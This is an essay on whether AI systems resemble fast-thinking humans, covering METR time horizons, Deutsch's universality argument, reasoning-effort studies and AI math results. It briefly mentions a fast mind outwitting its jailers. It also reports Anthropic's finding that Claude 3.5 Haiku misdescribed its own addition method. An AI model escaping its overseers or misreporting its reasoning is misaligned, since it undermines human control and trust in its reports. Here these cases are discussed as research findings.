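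People disagree about how far faster thinking could make up for limited computing power. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether AI could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed stock of chips. In this scenario, better AIs would get more out of each experiment and use the results to build even better AIs, until ten years of progress took about six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds several times during the project and were not confident.

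The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research suits current systems unusually well. A laboratory that wants a more efficient training method mainly needs to know whether a method works, and persistent trial and error can find that out without new theory. This is a good reason to expect larger gains in AI research than in biology, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because every trial still uses computing power.

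### Work that lasts longer

An engineer who can do an hour's work on a project can usually do a week's work on it too, and a faster engineer would finish sooner. If AI systems are like fast humans, the same should be true of them. If they can do the hour's work but not the week's, speed is the wrong basis for comparing them with humans.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. Researchers find out how long skilled people take on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours,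 however long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed, mostly because they take fewer steps.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), reports that GPT-4 could manage tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and that OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks are too easy to measure longer horizons reliably. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, later estimated 30 to 40 hours for the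 best available models by extrapolating from a general index of ability.

These numbers come from unusually tidy tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR points out that software must be able to score every task and that none involves working with other people. The people it timed were also new to each project, like freelancers, and someone who already knew the code could often finish much sooner.

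Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents succeeded on their own at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35 percent of the time, up from 13 percent. The kind of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

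In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates the length of real tasks that agents can complete 80 percent of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap comes from timing newcomers instead of experts, which by one estimate inflates task lengths up to tenfold. Naam reasonably attributes the rest to the messiness of real work.

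### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in 2025 for why agents do worse on longer tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of finishing then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive sample halves over a fixed period. If h is the 50 percent time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

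P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a two-hour task 25 percent of the time and an eight-hour task 0.4 percent of the time. Its chance of completing a 40-hour week of work would be about one in a trillion. With a 16-hour horizon, the chance would be 18 percent for the same week but only 0.1 percent for a 160-hour month. To succeed 99 times in 100, the agent with the 16-hour horizon would be limited to tasks of about 14 minutes.

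Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. Later data allow rough checks of two predictions. If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. Doubling a task's length should also square the chance of success.

| Case | Starting figure | Ord's model predicts | Measured |
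|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, length at 80% success | 59 minutes at 50% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, length at 80% success | 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, length at 80% success | At least 16 hours at 50% | At least 5 hours | About 4 hours |
| OpenAI's agents in October, success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 46% on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 21% | 35% |

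The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate clearly doesn't fit them, though METR had few tasks of the right length and the estimates are noisy. In all three METR cases, agents failed at short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict. OpenAI's agents did better than predicted as tasks got longer, but its researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may hand over a long one only when it suits an agent.

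METR's repeated runs are stronger evidence against the simple version of the model. METR gives an agent six separate attempts at each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so by Ord's formula, it should have succeeded on all six attempts or failed all six on fewer than 7 percent of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours.

GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. It seems to have lacked something that some tasks required, though it had no trouble with others of the same length. A longer job would still be riskier for such an agent, because it is more likely to include a step the agent can't do.

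A fast agent has time to try again. If someone can easily check the results, six independent attempts would raise the chance of finishing the week's work from 18 to 69 percent. But further attempts achieve nothing if the agent fails for the same reason each time. Retrying works best in fields such as mathematics, where results are easy to check. Patel notes that an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

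Ord also observed that people's success fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. People may be better at noticing and fixing a mistake before it ruins the work, and they learn about a project as they go. A person sped up a hundred times would keep both advantages.

### Equal time and equal money

A more direct test gives people and AI systems the same job and the same amount of time. METR did this in November 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning research problems, such as making code run faster. When both had two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

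A human working ten times faster than the experts should have stayed ahead throughout, with the equivalent of 20 hours' work done after two hours and 320 after 32. The agents of 2024 tried out solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts did, but they gained much less from additional time. OpenAI found a similar pattern in April 2025 with PaperBench, a test of replicating published AI papers from scratch. The company's o1 model led at first, but doctoral-level researchers overtook it after about 24 hours.

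Those models are now far out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a newer METR experiment that compares money instead of time. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work, on each further 1 percent improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

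The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved about 1.5 and 1 percent, while $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4 percent at METR's estimated rate. Agents were better value than people only on budgets below $3,300 at most, and some models were not better value at any budget. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and a model's guesses. METR also did not test the GPT-6 models. But as in 2024, agents did best on small budgets, and people pulled ahead as the budget grew.

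## Whether enough time would let a human think anything a machine can

When METR gave people and AI agents the same tasks, the people gained more from extra time than the agents did. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the much stronger claim that a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that any machine or alien could. If he is right, a machine can think faster or remember more than we do, but it cannot have ideas that we could never grasp.

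### Deutsch's argument

Patel, in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. His answer, filled out from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, which means that it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. So the only hardware limits on what a person can think are speed and memory.
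3. People can extend both, by adding to their own brains whatever technology makes a machine faster or gives it more memory.
4. A person can create any explanation that anything can create.
5. So no machine can have a wider range of thought than a person.

Someone might object that love, or mathematical insight, needs a special kind of brain tissue that some minds have and others lack. Deutsch replies that such tissue affects the rest of the brain only by sending electrical signals and changing chemical levels, so a device that computed the right signals and levels could do the same job for a person born without the tissue.

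### Running a program and understanding it

The claim that brains are universal computers is easy to confuse with its converse, that a computer can do whatever a brain does. Deutsch defends the converse in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He argues from the laws of physics that, for any physical object, some program could reproduce its behavior in as much detail as we like, given enough time and memory. He concludes that AGI, which he defines as a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, must be possible. His argument is also a reason to think whole brain emulation is possible in principle.

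The argument that machines can't think anything humans can't requires brains to be able to do whatever computers do. In one sense they can, because anyone who can follow simple instructions can carry out any program by hand. Alan Turing based his idealized computer on a human clerk working with pencil and paper.

To be universal in the mathematician's sense, the clerk needs an unlimited supply of paper. A brain, like a laptop, has a finite number of possible states, so neither is universal in that sense. Notes and computers ease this limit, and Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. But paper doesn't increase how much a person can keep in mind at once. A theory might have so many interlocking parts that nobody could see how they fit together, even if they were all written down.

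Deutsch thinks humans have memory to spare. He pointed out that while he was talking to Patel, he wasn't using his ability to play the piano or drive a car. This shows that a conversation doesn't use all of a person's memory, but it is weak evidence about how much memory the hardest theories would need. Deutsch also guesses that even an ape's brain, which has far less memory, could hold a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, though he thinks doing so would be highly immoral.

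A more serious difficulty is that people can carry out a program without understanding what it does. A clerk who ran one of the language models of 2024 by hand, at one arithmetic operation a second, would need between 3,000 and 30,000 years for each token, and might be unable to read the language of the answer. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. Many philosophers disagree and hold that the man, rules and paper together understand Chinese. But they agree that the man alone does not, and Deutsch's argument is about what the man could understand. Being able to run every program therefore doesn't guarantee that a person could grasp every explanation, and Deutsch needs a separate reason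 to think a person could.

He could reply that nobody should work as a clerk. If engineers built the extra hardware into a person's brain, the new program might become part of that person's own thinking. That may be so, but someone with a machine's speed and memory and several new brain modules is no longer just a human with more time. The fast-human description compares machines with people as they are, only faster. Augmentation would show at most that people could turn themselves into something as capable as the machine.

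### Why some people learn less than others

If people can create any explanation, it is puzzling that they differ so much in what they learn. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's license. He asked whether those people could have invented the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch answered that they could, if they first acquired the right ideas. He accepts that brain damage limits some people, but thinks a problem this common must lie in people's software, by which he means what they have learned and want to learn. He has a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives soon learned a language they had never wanted to speak, because they had to migrate to a country that used it. Someone who thinks mainly in terms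 of pride and fear would have to learn much more than English to understand quantum computers, but Deutsch sees no step that they could not take.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which is what we might expect if brains differ in hardware from birth. Deutsch suggested that adults may unknowingly respond to some trait that the twins share. A high score might then come from, for example, how well people treated a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. This is possible, but it requires families who have never met to respond to the same unidentified trait in the same way. Inherited differences in the brain are a simpler explanation.

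Even so, inherited differences don't refute Deutsch, because they could make one person learn ten times more slowly than another without putting any idea permanently out of reach. Testing this would mean giving slow learners several hundred years and a good reason to keep studying, which nobody can do. If people do differ in which ideas they can ever understand, as well as in how fast they learn, the fast-human description becomes less clear, because we would have to specify which human.

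### The fast dog

The best-known argument on the other side is in *Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that thinks very fast. Like the people in Yudkowsky's story, such a mind could probably outwit slower jailers. At a million times their speed, it could do a few years of planning in a couple of their minutes. "Strong superhumanity" would also involve a better kind of mind. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours.

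Almost everyone answers that they would not. Deutsch would agree, since he thinks animals don't create explanations. When Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, Deutsch attributed this to a very sophisticated inherited program. In his view, a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to escape. More speed would not give it that concept.

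Vinge and Deutsch both put people a step above dogs, but they disagree about whether a further step is possible. Vinge suspects that some possible minds are as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Deutsch holds that the step from animals to people was the last of its kind, and in his book he compares it to the invention of modern numerals. Simpler systems of writing numbers run out of symbols. With ten digits whose value depends on their position, we can write any whole number, so no later system can write more of them. The comparison is good, but we can prove that ten digits are enough. Nobody has a comparable proof that people can reach every explanation, or a definition of "explanation" exact enough to permit one.

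According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees thinks that, just as we can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes can't, aliens might comprehend something that we couldn't, however much hardware we added to our brains. Bostrom also argues that the quality of thinking is separate from its speed. He points to people who think normally in most respects but cannot recognize a simple tune, because they lack a particular ability that general intelligence doesn't supply. There could be other abilities that every human lacks. A machine that had them might solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond us, even if it were no faster than a brain.

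Deutsch's device would presumably restore the ability to recognize tunes, but extra time alone would not. Still, a person who cannot hear a melody can learn its notes, analyze its structure and understand why other people enjoy it. Bostrom's example is therefore better evidence of a gap in experience or skill than of a limit on what someone can understand.

Patel asked Deutsch what could falsify his view that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch said no experiment could, because the view is philosophical. He defends it by demanding an explanation for why any particular problem should be beyond us. Without one, he argues, we could just as well claim that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. Mathematicians do have such explanations. They can prove that no general method settles every mathematical question, but this limits machines as much as people. If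 a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, Deutsch thinks we could still name the function and study its properties.

This is a sensible objection to anyone who declares a particular problem insoluble, but it is weaker support for the claim that people can explain everything. A dog could not tell us which ideas it was missing. If some ideas were beyond humans, we probably could not describe them either, and would lack good explanations for our limits, just as we do now. It is reasonable to treat Deutsch's claim as an open conjecture.

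Time alone might not be enough even if Deutsch is right. Vinge doubts that a mind of fixed capacity could make use of an unlimited life. He thinks that within a few millennia it would only be repeating its earlier thoughts. This would also apply to a whole brain emulation. If Deutsch is right, an emulation could in principle understand anything that a later AI discovered, but its owners might have to expand its capacity first.

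### Whether search can replace insight

Speed might also substitute for quality by letting a mind try every possibility. With unlimited time, it would eventually reach any answer that a cleverer mind could find, provided it could recognize the answer.

Suppose a problem consists of yes-or-no choices, with rules about which choices can go together. One choice has two possible settings, two choices have four, and each further choice doubles the number, so n choices have 2ⁿ combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second can get through 46 choices in about 20 hours. The number of extra choices that a machine s times faster can handle in the same time is:

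extra choices = log₂(s)

A million-fold speedup adds about 20 choices, so the faster machine can handle 66. Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000 adds only 13. A problem with 100 choices would take the first computer about 40 trillion years and the one a million times faster about 40 million.

A better method can achieve far more than a faster computer. When each rule involves at most three of the choices, computer scientists have long known methods that multiply the work by only about 1.3 for each added choice. If each step took the same time as before, the original computer could use such a method to handle about 120 choices in a day, a gain of more than 70, compared with 20 from the million-fold speedup.

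For decades, many researchers assumed that the factor could never shrink all the way to 1. This was the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. They run in a time of

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O allows for a constant multiplier. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so each added choice eventually costs less and less. The improvement is much too slow to matter in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. Even in a favorable case, with as many rules as choices, and after several improvements, the answer was about 2⁴²⁰ rules.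 The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

Nobody has proved that all such problems must stay hard. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) gives the example of Sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer that can check an answer quickly can always find one quickly too, and it was still open in late November. If the answer is yes, and someone turns the proof into a practical method, insight will lose much of its advantage over search for problems of this kind.

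Explanations are harder to search for than Sudoku solutions. A 500-word page has about 2,500 letters. At Zheng and Meister's rate of one bit per letter, there are roughly 2²⁵⁰⁰ plausible pages of English, and a machine a million times faster would cut the exponent by only 20. The searcher would also have to recognize the right page. Software can check a formal proof line by line, but no program can confirm that a page of physics contains the correct theory of gravity. So speed can substitute for quality of thought only where someone can check the answers and has unlimited time. A fast dog would never list the possibilities and couldn't recognize the right one.

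### Whether people can follow what AI discovers

Deutsch's claim would look much weaker if an AI proved something that the best mathematicians could not follow after years of trying. The discoveries of 2026 have not been like that. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes a proof that used familiar tools in a new area. The OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had made little progress mainly because they believed the conjecture in question was true. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can put people off working on it, and he expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

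Both mathematicians describe results that people could have reached if they had spent their time differently. This supports the idea that humans could think what today's systems think, but it is weaker evidence about future systems. The evidence is also somewhat selected, because a proof that nobody could follow would be harder to publish and celebrate.

People may come to rely on AI to explain discoveries as well as make them. Majdoddin's analysis of Anthropic's algorithm appeared within days of the refutation, but Anthropic's Claude models developed the proofs and drafted the text. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that AI now seems likely to do most of the solving, which leaves people to verify and explain, at least until next year. He would have preferred a human to refute his hypothesis, because a person can share the thinking that led to a solution, which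 is often worth more than the solution.

Deutsch would probably not count any of these systems as a general intelligence yet. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to him that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him if the model could also explain how it had found the solution and why it had chosen that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his reason, that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". Claude did much of the mathematics in Majdoddin's work, but Majdoddin made the kind of choices Deutsch has in mind when he chose the research questions and decided which directions to pursue.

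The test is reasonable for Deutsch's idea of a person, but it doesn't measure the range of ideas a system can have. A system that solved every problem people gave it but never chose its own would fail, and it could still have ideas that no human could reach.

### A scale that leaves out speed

Deutsch divides minds into those that can create explanations and those that can't. Genewein and colleagues instead treat machine intelligence as a continuum that ends in "Universal AI", a theoretical ideal. Two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed a formal measure of this kind in 2007. It scores an agent, π, by how well it would do across every environment that a computer could simulate:

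Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a whole simulated world. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Σ means adding up the results for all the environments.

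Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second would score 0.225 + 0.0125 = 0.2375. An all-rounder that earned 0.7 in both would score 0.175 + 0.0875 = 0.2625, so it would count as more intelligent.

On this scale a dog, a person and a language model all get a score, and no threshold separates people from the rest. The highest score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so any real machine falls short of it, and there is room on the scale above humans. But a higher score only means more reward, which an agent might earn by making fewer mistakes, so it doesn't imply thoughts that people could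 never follow. Deutsch objects to the whole approach. He says that thinking of an AGI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is like treating infections by balancing the bodily humors.

The measure also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The choice of programming language affects the weights and can change which of two agents scores higher.

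The formula ignores how long an agent takes to choose an action. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits until the agent acts. A whole brain emulation that made the same choices as the original person at 10,000 times the speed would get the same score. It could score higher only by using the extra thinking time to make better choices.

In his 1987 essay "Fast Thinking", the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to Searle that speed is an essential part of intelligence. He argued that a creature that cannot work out what matters in a changing situation soon enough to act on it is not intelligent in practice, however elaborate its thoughts. The man in the Chinese room, who seems to show that a program can produce perfect answers without understanding, would be far too slow to hold a conversation. Dennett allowed that perhaps only something built much like a brain could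 run the right program quickly enough. Biology would then matter because it made thinking fast, but Searle would still have given no reason to believe that neurons had some further power to produce understanding.

Dennett's argument matters for forecasts because "given enough time" can cover thousands of years. Suppose a machine worked out in a week how to break into a bank's computers, and a person could have found the same method in 3,000 years. The method would be within human range by Deutsch's standard, but the bank would still have only a week to defend itself.

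## Whether machines reason the way people do

Even if people and machines can reach the same ideas, they may reason differently. A machine can resemble a human reasoner by giving the same answers, by finding the same problems hard and making the same mistakes, or by going through the same internal steps. Giving the same answers is not enough to justify a forecaster in picturing the machine as a fast engineer, because that picture also implies that the machine will struggle where an engineer would.

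Getting the same answer doesn't imply using the same steps. Suppose three pupils add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Ann starts at 1 and adds the numbers one at a time. Ben does the same from 100 down. Cara notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make 50 pairs that each add to 101, so she multiplies 50 by 101. All three get 5,050. If the list runs to 1,000, Ann and Ben need about ten times as long, while Cara needs hardly any longer. Timing therefore shows that Cara uses a different method, but someone would have to see their working to tell Ann's method from Ben's.

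A whole brain emulation would, by definition, give the same answers as the person it copies, find the same problems hard, and reason through the same steps. For language models, any claim that they resemble people in more than their answers needs evidence.

### Thinking time and tokens

In 2025, the neuroscientists Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared how much effort people and reasoning models needed to solve the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they used seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted reasoning tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware.

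Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 within a type of problem and 0.97 across types, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one measure accounts for, so token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times within a type. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it compares only seven averages and mostly shows that both people and models need little effort for sums and much more for grid puzzles.

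A model might have learned to write more whenever a problem looks hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) makes that less likely by using problems whose form gives no clue to their difficulty. Each problem gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. After allowing for the length of the text, Arthur found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 between how long 120 people took and how many tokens seven reasoning models wrote, so the token counts accounted for 5 to 30 percent of the variation in people's times. DeepSeek-V3, an older model without special training in reasoning, had a correlation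 of 0.20, and the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 was too small to be reliable.

People and DeepSeek-R1 were more alike in their mistakes than in their effort. People chose correctly 82.5 percent of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8 percent of the time on those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing. Some of the items it got wrong may be ambiguous, so nobody could do well on them.

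Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produces its answers. They made OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B write more reasoning, less, or none, and its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for double-digit ones. They suspect that models write more on harder problems because they learned from examples that paired harder problems with longer answers.

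Hu and Wang's replies to this objection vary in strength. They found that the match with human times stays the same whether a model's effort setting is low, medium or high. But on arithmetic the setting hardly changed the number of tokens, so the match could hardly have changed either. Their comparisons of easier and harder sums, such as adding two numbers against adding three, are more convincing. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder sums. Carrying a digit reliably slows people down when a sum is written in numerals but not when it is written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference. Hu and Wang also cite an experiment that counts against simple copying. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, the smaller models produced similar-looking text, but their average correlation with human times fell from 0.64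 to 0.34.

The likeness doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested models on invented words. One model, o4-mini, used more tokens on items that took people longer, but the paper found no general correspondence between token use and how long people took. People often accept a default option to avoid the trouble of deciding, but in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, adding a default roughly tripled the cost of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning.

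De Varda and colleagues have since said that their result concerns how demanding problems are, not how they are solved. Dujmović, one of their critics, compares people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer to travel farther, but we can't tell from this whether either has wings.

### Belief and logic

People reason worse when logic leads somewhere they don't believe. Take the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." Many people accept it because the conclusion is true, though the conclusion doesn't follow. (Put "lawns" in place of "roses" and the mistake is obvious.)

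In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that people and language models both did better on three kinds of reasoning problem when the logic agreed with what they knew of the world. On simple inferences, both were nearly always right and belief made little difference. It mattered more for arguments like the one about roses, and it also mattered for the Wason selection task, the hardest of the three. In a standard version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver has to choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people miss the 7, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back. They do much better if the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults and the cards show people's drinks and ages.

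Newer models show less of this bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found it in 12 of 14 models, with an average gap of 10.8 percentage points between believable and unbelievable arguments. The small Llama 3.2 3B scored 82 percent when logic and belief agreed and 35 percent when they conflicted, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.2 and 98.4 percent. A trained logician would probably have a small gap too, so a small gap doesn't make a model unlike all people. But GPT-OSS-20B was one of the models whose token counts best matched human times in Arthur's experiment, so a model can resemble ordinary people in which problems take it more work without showing much of their bias.

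Similar mistakes could also have different causes. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) looks for the cause in how models represent validity and plausibility internally. Kim and colleagues, whose study is summarized in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found that models learn ways of reasoning that ignore content, but that the models' knowledge of the world interferes with them. Some psychologists similarly explain the human bias as a quick judgment of plausibility that interferes with slower logic. Nobody has shown that the two kinds of interference work alike.

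### How a model adds two numbers

To learn about the steps themselves, researchers have to look inside the model. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. The team trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity using parts that were easier for people to interpret. They then mapped how the parts influenced one another, and tested the map by suppressing some parts and checking whether the output changed as expected.

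The model added the numbers along parallel routes. One estimated the answer at around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. Exactly one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so a close enough estimate and the last digit together determine the answer, 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got there, it described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

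The mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the schoolbook method, but it learned to add by being trained to predict answers, using whatever calculation worked. The difference matters for long numbers. Someone who can carry digits can add two twenty-digit numbers in the same way, only with more steps. The model's two routes would work only if the estimate were within about five of the twenty-digit answer. This is one reason models do better when they write out the working or use a calculator.

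People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings. None of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. So a false explanation is not in itself a sign of an inhuman mind. The evidence of a difference is the model's use of two parallel routes, but this evidence is limited because people doing mental arithmetic also estimate and check last digits. Anthropic's method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

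The written reasoning of newer models is a better guide to how they reached an answer than an explanation given afterwards, but it is not an exact record of the computation. De Varda told MIT News that it often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and thinks that models, like people, probably do the actual reasoning outside language. Arthur cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped as much as written reasoning on some tasks, and others in which models reasoned without writing any words. If developers build future systems to reason without words, token counts will no longer indicate how hard a problem is for a system.

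### An alien intelligence, or a human prejudice

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it is a mistake to attribute human reasoning to machines. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and argues that we lack good ways of measuring it. She would borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because they also can't rely on asking their subjects what they are thinking.

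Her cautionary tale is about Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. The horse was reacting to tiny movements that people made when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst had to change the conditions to discover this, because more sums under the same conditions would not have exposed it.

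In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues gave people and AI puzzles in colored grids and asked for the rule behind each answer as well as the answer. OpenAI's o3 was about as accurate as people when it received the grids as text, but its rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. Judging o3 by accuracy alone would have overstated how well it grasped the intended ideas.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf reply that judging machines by human methods can itself be a bias. They describe two errors. One is to conclude from a failure that a model lacks an ability, when something incidental caused the failure. Lampinen found a case of this in research on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Models had done worse than people, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave a model a short prompt with some examples, it did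 better than the people had. The other error is to dismiss a success because the model didn't reach it as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf think we should accept any method that gives correct answers across a wide range of new cases as real competence, however strange it is.

They are right about competence, and Mitchell could agree, since her objection to o3 is that its rules would fail on new cases. But their argument doesn't support describing machine intelligence as a fast human. If machines can be competent in ways that aren't human, we can predict less about what they will do from what we know about capable people.

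### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the hardest test of whether machines can get right answers. Since September 2026, AI has solved hundreds of open problems, and the proofs differ greatly in style.

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The famous question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, by describing a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all of them worked throughout, then:

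130 billion tokens ÷ 10,000 agents = 13 million tokens per agent

13 million tokens ÷ 316,800 seconds = 41 tokens a second

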